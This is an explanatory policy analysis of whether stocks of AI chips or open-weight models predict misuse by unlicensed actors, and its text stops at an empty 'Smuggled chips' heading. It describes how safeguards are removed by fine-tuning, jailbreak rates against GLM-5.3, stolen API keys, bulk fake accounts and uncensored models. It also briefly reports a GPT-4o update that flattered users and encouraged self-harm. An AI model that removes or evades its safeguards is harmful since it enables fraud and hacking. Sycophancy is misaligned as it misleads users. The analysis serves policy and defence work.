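# Do Total Stocks of Compute or Open Model Weights Predict Misuse by Unlicensed Actors?

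## The question and the terms it uses

Many policies on artificial intelligence (AI) target its inputs. Governments restrict sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, and legislators debate whether developers may publish powerful models for anyone to download. In July 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, said it wanted governments to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian states and to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models. It said it was not advocating a ban on downloadable models.

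Regulators are drawn to inputs partly because inputs can be counted. A chip has a buyer and a delivery address, and a published model is on a public website. The people who misuse AI are much harder to count, and many never asked for permission. They log in with stolen accounts, buy smuggled chips or download a free model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. According to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, an account of the centre's findings in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, the attackers combine hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

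A government can have a fair idea of how many chips and published models exist but very little idea of how many reach unlicensed actors, meaning people outside any system of permission. The question here is whether the total predicts misuse when much of the harm comes from these people.

### Compute, training and weights

Policy documents switch between two meanings of "compute". It can mean hardware, chiefly the specialised chips in data centres, or the amount of calculation those chips have performed on a task. The amount of calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a US law journal, compares this amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

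Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips continuously for 100 days, and each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company has used up that much compute in the second sense but none in the first, because the chips are still there and can do the same again.

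Training is the process that produces a model. The developer feeds in a huge number of examples, and each time the model makes errors, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, which are called weights. A finished model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of weights and much shorter code to run them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with the main stage of training taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

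Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. One request takes far less compute than training did, although the requests to a popular service can together exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. The gap between a single request and training matters a good deal for misuse, because a person who already has the weights pays only for inference. The developer has already paid for the training, perhaps a year earlier and in another country.

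Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, so some laws use training compute as a trigger for regulation. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that compute does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

### Using a provider's model and running a copy

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access that developers can give to their models. At the most restricted end, nobody outside the company can use the model. With more access, people can use it through an app, connect their own software to it, or adapt it on the company's machines. The model is closed in all of these cases because the company keeps the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish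 weights do not publish the training data or training code.

A recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 16 July 2026. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated it about level with the best publicly available models of early 2026.

A closed model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can check who the customer is, screen requests and answers, keep records, and close the account. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine or a rented one, and the developer doesn't see the requests or answers.

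Someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that scan inputs and outputs, and a person who runs the model alone can leave them out. Others are habits of refusal that the developer trained into the weights. Further training, called fine-tuning, can remove these and costs far less than the original training. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, warns that people with direct access to weights can remove built-in protections. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so defences can only make removal harder.

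Safeguards on closed models also fail when users find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around them, but the provider can notice and fix the flaw. A model without refusals is also not necessarily a highly capable one. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its open gpt-oss models stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability even after fine-tuning for harmful purposes, as Bengio and colleagues note.

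Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it, run it and pass it on.

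### Stock and flow

The stock of an input is the total amount in existence at one time. The flow is the amount added during a period, such as the chips that manufacturers ship in a year. If S is the stock, F the additions and R the retirements,

S (end of year) = S (start of year) + F − R.

For chips, R is clearly above zero, because hardware breaks and owners scrap it. For published weights, R is close to zero. Old models become less appealing as better ones appear, but they still exist, and their files are easy to copy any number of times. A government can in principle reduce the number of chips in a country, but it can at most slow additions to the stock of open models. Both stocks are also hard to measure, because chips differ from one another and so do models.

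### Licensed and unlicensed access

Both AI providers and states can license the use of AI. A provider approves accounts on certain terms and can grant different levels of access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have special tiers for vetted security researchers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the companies for setting such tiers ad hoc, without shared standards. A state may require an export licence before a company sends a controlled technology abroad or lets a foreign national use it within the country.

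The second kind long concerned mostly chips and other hardware. Then, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US lifts export restrictions* (2026) calls this the first major US use of export control law directly against AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026) reports that the government let selected organisations use Mythos again late in the month. On 30 June the government withdrew all the controls. The Commerce Secretary's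 announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks". Diversion is the movement of an input from licensed to unlicensed actors.

During those weeks, a paying customer in Paris lacked the state's permission to use the models, while a US citizen in Ohio lacked only the provider's. The order did not remove any chips or withdraw any published models, so the stock was the same on 13 June as on 11 June, even though licensed access to these two models had dropped to almost nothing. The order would not have affected a person running a downloaded model at home.

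From here on, "licensed access" to a model means having the provider's permission to use it. For chips, it means holding any export licence the law requires. "Export licence" also refers to a government's permission to use a model.

An unlicensed actor is someone who uses an input without that permission, or through a channel where nobody grants or refuses it. Examples include buyers of stolen logins and customers of the underground markets that, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), now sell jailbroken models. The term describes how someone gets the input and doesn't imply wrongdoing, so it also covers everyone who downloads an open model, including students, researchers and businesses that mean no harm. Some of these models come with a copyright licence, and the one for Meta's Llama models is fairly restrictive, but nobody vets the people who download them.

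Licensed users can misuse models too. A scammer who opens an ordinary account has licensed access until the provider finds out. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) observes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, and cites a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. This is evidence against blaming open models for most misuse, but it is weaker than it looks because providers can monitor their own services, while nobody monitors private copies of open models.

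### Three different claims

People who argue about limits on chips or open models tend to run three claims together:

- **Correlation:** where or when the stock is larger, there is more misuse.
- **Forecasting:** someone who knows today's stock can predict future misuse better than someone who knows only the past record of misuse.
- **Causation:** if a government made the stock smaller and changed nothing else, there would be less misuse.

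Correlations over time are easy to find. If the numbers of chips, published models, AI users and reports of AI misuse all grow over the same years, each will correlate with the others and with anything else that grew, such as the electricity consumption of data centres.

A measure can predict an outcome without causing it. Suppose companies install more chips because demand for AI is rising, and demand among criminals is rising too. The chip count might then predict fraud quite well, and a police force could use it to decide how many investigators to hire. But removing chips might not reduce fraud, because the fraudsters may need very few of them or may have another way to operate if one is blocked.

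The causal claim can also be true without a correlation. The countries with the most chips may also have the best policing and the most careful companies. They might then have no more misuse than other countries, or less, even if each additional chip makes misuse slightly easier.

The case for limiting the stock depends on the causal claim. Nobody can withdraw weights that are already public, so for open weights the claim has to be that future misuse would be lower if developers published fewer models, or less capable ones, from now on.

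### A stolen account and a downloaded model

Suppose a fraudster in Britain buys a stolen login to an American chatbot and uses it to write messages to her victims. Suppose also that a hacker in Britain downloads a Chinese open model, removes its refusals and runs it on a rented machine to look for weaknesses in company networks. What could an official learn about either of them from the number of AI chips in Britain?

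The total stock of compute is almost no help in predicting misuse by a fraudster who uses a stolen account. Her requests run on the provider's chips, which may well be in another country. If chips became scarce, the provider might raise its prices, but the account's real owner would pay. How long she can carry on depends on how well the provider protects logins and how quickly it spots odd behaviour.

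The hacker needs only enough chips to run one model. If Britain's total stock of chips halved, he could probably still find enough there or rent them abroad. He depends most on a capable model that a developer elsewhere has trained and published, which a count of those chips doesn't include.

A worldwide count of chips might predict misuse better, because chips anywhere can be used to train the next open model, and plentiful chips make inference cheaper. Low cost matters to some attackers. In the cases that the National Cyber Security Centre described, the weaknesses were already known and the tools were common, but attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost. Price matters to a hacker who rents a machine by the hour to run a model day and night, but not to the fraudster with the stolen login, who pays nothing.

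## What counts as the stock

"The stock" means something different for compute than for model weights, because compute is what economists call a rival good, meaning that one person's use leaves less of it for others, while weights are non-rival. The British hacker needs both. Nobody else can use the machine while he rents it, but everyone else can still download the weights after he does.

Even inside a single company, a chip being used for one job is unavailable for another. Google owns more AI computing power than any other firm, but much of it is unavailable to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google rents a large portion to other companies or needs it for other work, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and how capable AI models are.

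The first public copy of a new model's weights can let people do things they couldn't do before without a provider's permission. A second copy on another website adds very little. It keeps the model available if the first site deletes the file, but it doesn't make the model any better at planning an attack. Running the model takes chips, so ten people who each run it need roughly ten times as much hardware as one.

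For chips, then, a total makes sense. If there are n<sub>j</sub> chips of type j, each of which performs p<sub>j</sub> operations a second, and an Nvidia H100 performs p<sub>H</sub>, the stock is

K = Σ n<sub>j</sub> × (p<sub>j</sub> / p<sub>H</sub>).

For weights, a maximum is more informative. If c<sub>i</sub> is how well the i-th public model does at some task, then the best that anyone can do with a downloaded model is

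B = max(c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>, …, c<sub>N</sub>).

Adding a chip always increases K slightly, but adding a model changes B only if it outperforms every earlier model at the task being measured. B can differ by task, since the best model for writing essays may not be the best for breaking into networks.

### How many AI chips there are

K is measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

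By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold compute equal to about 20 million of these units, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of it was not yet running, because data centres take time to install new chips. About 16 million units were in operation at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Most of Epoch's sales estimates are also uncertain by a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction. They don't subtract retired chips, though this probably matters little while the total grows so fast. They cover only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, so they exclude gaming cards in home computers, which can run small models.

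The total stock roughly tripled during 2025. A widely quoted newer figure, that AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, refers to the flow, which is the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* explains that this flow has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The stock has grown at a similar rate, by 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, the 20 million of late 2025 would have grown to a little over 30 million by mid-2026.

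*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the same chips' capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times over the same twelve months. Epoch's index of this capacity includes memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. By that index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s, although its lead in peak operations is much smaller. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a trial with Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half of it. Still, for someone who runs a downloaded model, 4.6 may be a more accurate figure than 2.6.

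Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. But companies often use compute they don't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the running stock if that was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Epoch thinks the rest probably serves smaller AI companies, systems that recommend videos and adverts, and people running open models, but it has no breakdown.

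Estimates of China's stock of compute depend heavily on what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the total, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million. Some of the difference could be due to timing, since the stock grows quickly, and ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, track chips to the country where they end up and find that about 10% of the compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States.

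ChinaTalk names smuggling and remote access as the biggest sources of its uncertainty. This is a problem for predicting misuse by unlicensed actors, because smuggled chips are the part of the stock they are most likely to hold. A count based on company accounts works best for chips in Google's and Microsoft's data centres.

### Four ways to count open models

The simplest measure is the number of models on hosting sites. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Very few were near the frontier. A student's experiment counts the same as a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

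Download counts show which models people want, but not how capable those models are or how many people have them. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and only five were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. One company's servers may download the same file many times, while a copy shared by a friend isn't counted.

A popular model can also be much less capable than others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has millions of downloads but is far from the best open model. It scores about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale combining many tests, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores about 152. That gap of about 11 points is larger than the 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

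Figures for actual use don't resolve this question, because open models' share can depend on whether we count text or money. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article about a September 2026 report by Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 were open. Yet closed models received 96% of developers' spending on models there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, but cheap open models can handle most of the text while receiving little of the spending.

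The third measure, altered copies, has the worst data. The thousands of models with disabled safeguards that Casper and colleagues report are a minimum. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe "numerous" open models that people have tuned for harmful tasks or stripped of safeguards. Researchers have tried to count the uncensored models on public sites, but nobody can count the copies that people alter and never publish.

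The fourth measure is the capability of the best public model. It excludes nearly all of the 200,000 models, and it is the only one of the four that directly measures what someone could do without a provider's permission. Researchers usually express it as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open model matching it.

### How far open models are behind

An open model's lag is the time from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test to the open model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a programmer who writes as yaroslavvb, applies this measure to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model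 at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have just reached, so it doesn't imply that an open model will match Fable 5 in 3.4 months.

In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, or 8 points on its index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the general lag had grown slightly. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its report gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, using different data on how long a task each model can complete.

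A measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous skill is more useful for predicting misuse than a measure of their general lag. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first such measurement for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

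The first part of the test was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. AISI sorted them by the skill they would demand of a person:

- 18 for someone technical with little knowledge of security
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years'
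- 8 for an expert with more than ten

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

In the second part, the models attacked simulated company networks on their own. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just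 four months ago* reports that the strongest closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack.

From these results, AISI concluded that leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. Its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. But the new range describes GLM-5.2 rather than leading open models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it came out. V4-Pro must therefore have been more than seven months behind on that test.

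AISI acknowledges other limits. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Because there were few of these networks, AISI gives the seven-month result less weight than the results from the 70 tasks. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results may slightly understate what those models can do. The hacking results don't measure the lag in other fields, such as biology.

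At best, GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The biggest uncertainty is whether open models will repeat the April jumps, and AISI warns that its results don't predict this.

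Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3, which scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry used an Epoch index of hacking ability and AISI used a different test, so the two results can't show whether the lag has grown since July, but in both it is a matter of months.

### Four hard cases

The four measures can respond to the same event in quite different ways:

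| Event | Models hosted | Downloads | Altered copies | Best public capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users post 1,000 near-identical variants of an old model | Up by 1,000 | Up a little | Up by 1,000 | No change |
| A developer publishes one much stronger model | Up by 1 | Up, perhaps by millions | No change at first | Up |
| A developer withdraws a model after people have downloaded it | Down by 1 | Past total unchanged | No change | No change for those who kept it |
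| A developer publishes a record-breaking model that few can run | Up by 1 | Up | Up by a few | Up for those with enough hardware |

The first of the thousand variants could matter if it has no refusals, even though the variants' lack of new capabilities seems to favor the last column. Someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model could then get one without refusals ready-made. The other 999 would hardly matter. Some harms require only an adequate model that somebody has altered. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. An official who watched only the best public model would miss this misuse.

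GLM-5.3 is a real example of a strong model whose release would raise a count of 200,000 hosted models by only 0.0005%. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that it can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The team works at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so a second test is useful. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

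When a developer withdraws a model, whether it still counts as part of the stock depends on how many people already have it. If a million people have downloaded the file, the withdrawal changes almost nothing. If the model was online for an hour and only 50 people have it, most of the world can't use it unless one of them posts it again. The number of downloads is a poor guide to capability, but in this case it is the best evidence of whether the withdrawal came in time.

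Kimi K3 is the obvious example of weights that are too large. Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who hold a copy can't run it. Anyone with enough disk space can store the file, which is about 1.56 terabytes, but Mozilla's suggested set-up has at least 64 AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, ask for at least eight GB300s.

For these people, B should be the maximum over only the models that fit their hardware. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6 on a capability index, about 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scores 40, about 23 points below. Both gaps are larger than the four-month lag suggests, because researchers measure that lag with models running in data centres. Some people can get around the hardware limit by renting. A criminal group with some money can hire eight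 GB300s for an afternoon, and others can pay a company that hosts Kimi K3, although the company can then see their requests. People with only a home computer have to wait for smaller models to improve. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

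## How unlicensed actors obtain models and chips

*Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts think the cost of good models and powerful hardware is one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. If so, the stock of chips could affect misuse through prices. But someone who can't afford eight GB300s, or a subscription to a leading closed model, can try to use somebody else's, and several ways of doing this make another person pay.

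### Accounts under false names

Many AI services offer free trials, and one person can use false identities to get many of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who use software to open accounts in bulk and spread one user's requests across them. This hides patterns that a provider's safety team might otherwise notice, and it makes the loss of any one account unimportant. Google linked such attempts to two hacking groups with ties to China.

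Kirk (2026) reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that the login company Okta logged more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in one month at an AI video company that offered free trials. The attempts came from only 251 internet addresses, or over 400 per address. The number of accounts created could be much smaller. Some operators collect the promotional credits that cloud companies give to new customers, then resell the access. One of these services had nearly 900 active users, which Okta learned only because the operators had misconfigured it.

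Many of the buyers may want AI for ordinary purposes. The leading US models are not available in China, and Kirk thinks people there are very probably getting around the restriction this way.

False accounts are hard to classify. If a provider bans a scammer and he returns under an invented name, he is an unlicensed actor, because the provider has already refused him. But the provider often can't tell him from a new customer.

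A larger stock of chips might enlarge this channel slightly, since a company with spare capacity can offer more generous trials, but identity checks probably matter more. Okta has not yet seen a sign-up fraud campaign that used passkeys, a form of login that is hard to create in bulk, so a provider could shrink the channel by requiring passkeys, without reducing its stock of chips.

### Stolen and resold access

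Businesses usually connect their software to a model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to be billed. Anyone with the key can use the account. Thieves find keys on infected computers and in code that developers have published by mistake. Okta examined one batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and found dozens of working keys, along with thousands of still-valid login sessions for technology and AI companies.

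Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant found some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before they shut the attackers out. In one case, the attackers made over 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. At almost $2 a call, these can't have been short chatbot questions.

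Often one group steals access and another uses it. Google describes criminals who break into companies and others who collect the stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One reseller charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, when a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google believes the business is profitable only with stolen keys. Kirk reports larger discounts elsewhere, of 70% to 90%, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider closes the account.

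The only estimate of volume comes from Kasada, a security company that monitors criminal marketplaces. The average number of paid AI accounts sold there rose from six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, and the higher rate would come to about 346,000 accounts over 90 days. This 640-fold rise is steep enough that a few large sellers could be responsible for most of it. Kasada also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells protection against this sort of abuse. The estimate also doesn't cover how long each account lasted or what the buyer did with it.

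*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled in 2026. *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, from the Japanese technology site ITmedia, reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply. Since prices rose even with more sellers, demand probably grew faster than supply, although some of the increase could reflect better and more expensive models. In either case, people paid more for stolen access to closed models even though good open models were free to download.

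More chips would have two opposite effects on the market for stolen keys. Companies would adopt AI more widely, so there would be more keys to steal. But legitimate access would also become cheaper, which would make stolen keys less valuable. Kirk expects the incentive to steal to grow as the best models become more expensive. A government that raised prices by cutting the stock of chips might therefore make theft more attractive. Another open model wouldn't add any keys to the market, though a good enough one could persuade some buyers to use it instead.

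### Other people's machines

An intruder who gets into a company's cloud account can rent chips in the company's name. ITmedia describes a case in which an attacker got in with a token that a developer had accidentally exposed, then switched on the victim's AI services, started several large machines and applied for a higher limit on graphics chips, all at the victim's expense.

Other intruders bring their own model. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The group has targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America. Because the model ran on the victim's machines, no AI company had a chance to screen the requests.

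This is the one channel that clearly depends on both stocks. The group must have a capable open model and a victim with hardware that can run it, so more of either gives it more options. But a national total of chips would be a crude predictor, because a hundred chips at a small firm with careless staff are probably more useful to an intruder than a million in Google's data centres. It is unclear how common the practice is, because the public evidence consists of individual cases and a victim may notice nothing except a large bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects the theft of AI access to overtake cryptocurrency mining on hijacked computers.

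### Downloaded models without safeguards

People can download models without stealing anything. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the first systematic count of "uncensored" models, which lack proper safeguards and will produce harmful content. Testing every model on Hugging Face was impractical because the site had more than 700,000 by June 2024. At ten minutes each, installation alone would have taken one machine about 13 years.

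The researchers instead looked at what each model was built from. A model's page often lists the older model its developer started from and the data used to adapt it. If the older model had no safeguards and someone had removed every refusal from the data, the new model probably has no safeguards either. The researchers gathered 17,104 text models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and 1,309 related datasets. From the descriptions, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as censored. They then trained a neural network to label the rest from the links between models and datasets. On labelled models held back from training, about 99% of those the network marked as uncensored had that label. In total, it found 11,598 uncensored models.

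To check the result, the team put 55 harmful questions to 84 of these uncensored models and 22 censored ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the questions on average, compared with 23% for the censored models. Models labeled "uncensored" therefore refuse much less often, though many still refuse fairly often.

About three quarters of the 11,598 models (8,647) are compressed copies of others, so the total overstates their variety. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. A compressed copy can't do anything the original couldn't, but it might run on a home computer that couldn't run the original, so these copies matter more than near-identical variants that only add to the count.

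The download figures need even more care. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. The ten most popular account for 85 million, or 47%. Most of the ten are ordinary general-purpose models, such as Mistral-7B and the GPT-Neo family, which the study counts because they lack adequate safeguards. Mistral-7B, a popular starting point for developers, had almost 20 million downloads, and there is no reason to think that most of those developers wanted it for crime. One GPT-Neo model has only 125 million weights, far too few to help much with anything difficult.

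The total is too low in another sense, because the researchers searched only Hugging Face and could find only models that people had published there with some description. A third of the 11,598 were also on other hosting sites, so deletion by Hugging Face would not have removed those from public view. Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% as not suitable for all audiences.

### The services built on them

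Lin and colleagues also looked for applications that used the models. They found 52 websites, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. One site had more than 14,000 active users. The team found another 229 applications on GitHub, but most were harmless and only 14 were for malicious services. Of the 16,106 listings they searched on three underground forums, 32 mentioned the models.

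Of the 52 websites, 71% also let customers choose a censored or closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of the services could have continued without open models.

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied "Malla", their term for malicious applications built on language models. Lin and colleagues write that the earlier study covered 212 services, which wrote fraudulent emails, built fake websites and produced code for attacks. The researchers identified eight underlying models. Some services used uncensored models and others used jailbreaks. The study covers an earlier generation of AI, but it still shows that one adequate model can support dozens of criminal businesses, so an official can learn very little from a count of models about how many such businesses exist.

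The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* reports that mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply with requests. Jailbreaking was still the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. One seller advertised a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to closed models, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks.

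Forum posts are only a rough indication of what criminals do. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same months, which Bitsight thinks is partly because people moved to private channels. A rise in talk about open models might also reflect curiosity. Still, GLM-5.2 came out during the study and interest in GLM grew, as one would expect if attackers respond to the capability of the best open models.

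More chips would help people who rent machines to run these models, but some already pay very little. One reseller on the forums listed GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, about 5% of the official price of $1.12. At that price, the seller may well not be paying for the computing power.

### Stolen weights

A thief could also copy a closed model's weights and run them privately. Mitchell reports that attackers stole a proprietary AI model and drug research from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish both unless it paid a ransom. In another case, they took source code and other material from a company that uses AI to generate media. Neither theft gave the attackers a frontier general-purpose model.

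In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group judged frontier models "highly resilient to direct compromise" and found that attackers were targeting the software around them instead. This is somewhat reassuring, but Google develops frontier models itself, and its judgment covers more kinds of attack than the theft of weights. A government that had copied a leading model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

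A slower way to take a model's abilities is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Google says distillation campaigns against its models are now regular, and that some have involved more than 100 million prompts, sent partly through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case that involved its most powerful models was illicit distillation.

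Distillation depends on the stock of chips because someone has to train the copy. Theft of the weights depends more on how many places hold them. A company that serves its model from 20 data centres has more copies to protect than one that uses two, so a build-out of hardware could make theft a little easier. Stolen weights would change the best public model only if the thief released them. A criminal who posted them online, instead of keeping them as a spy agency might, could close the four-month gap between open and closed models in a day.

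### Smuggled chips

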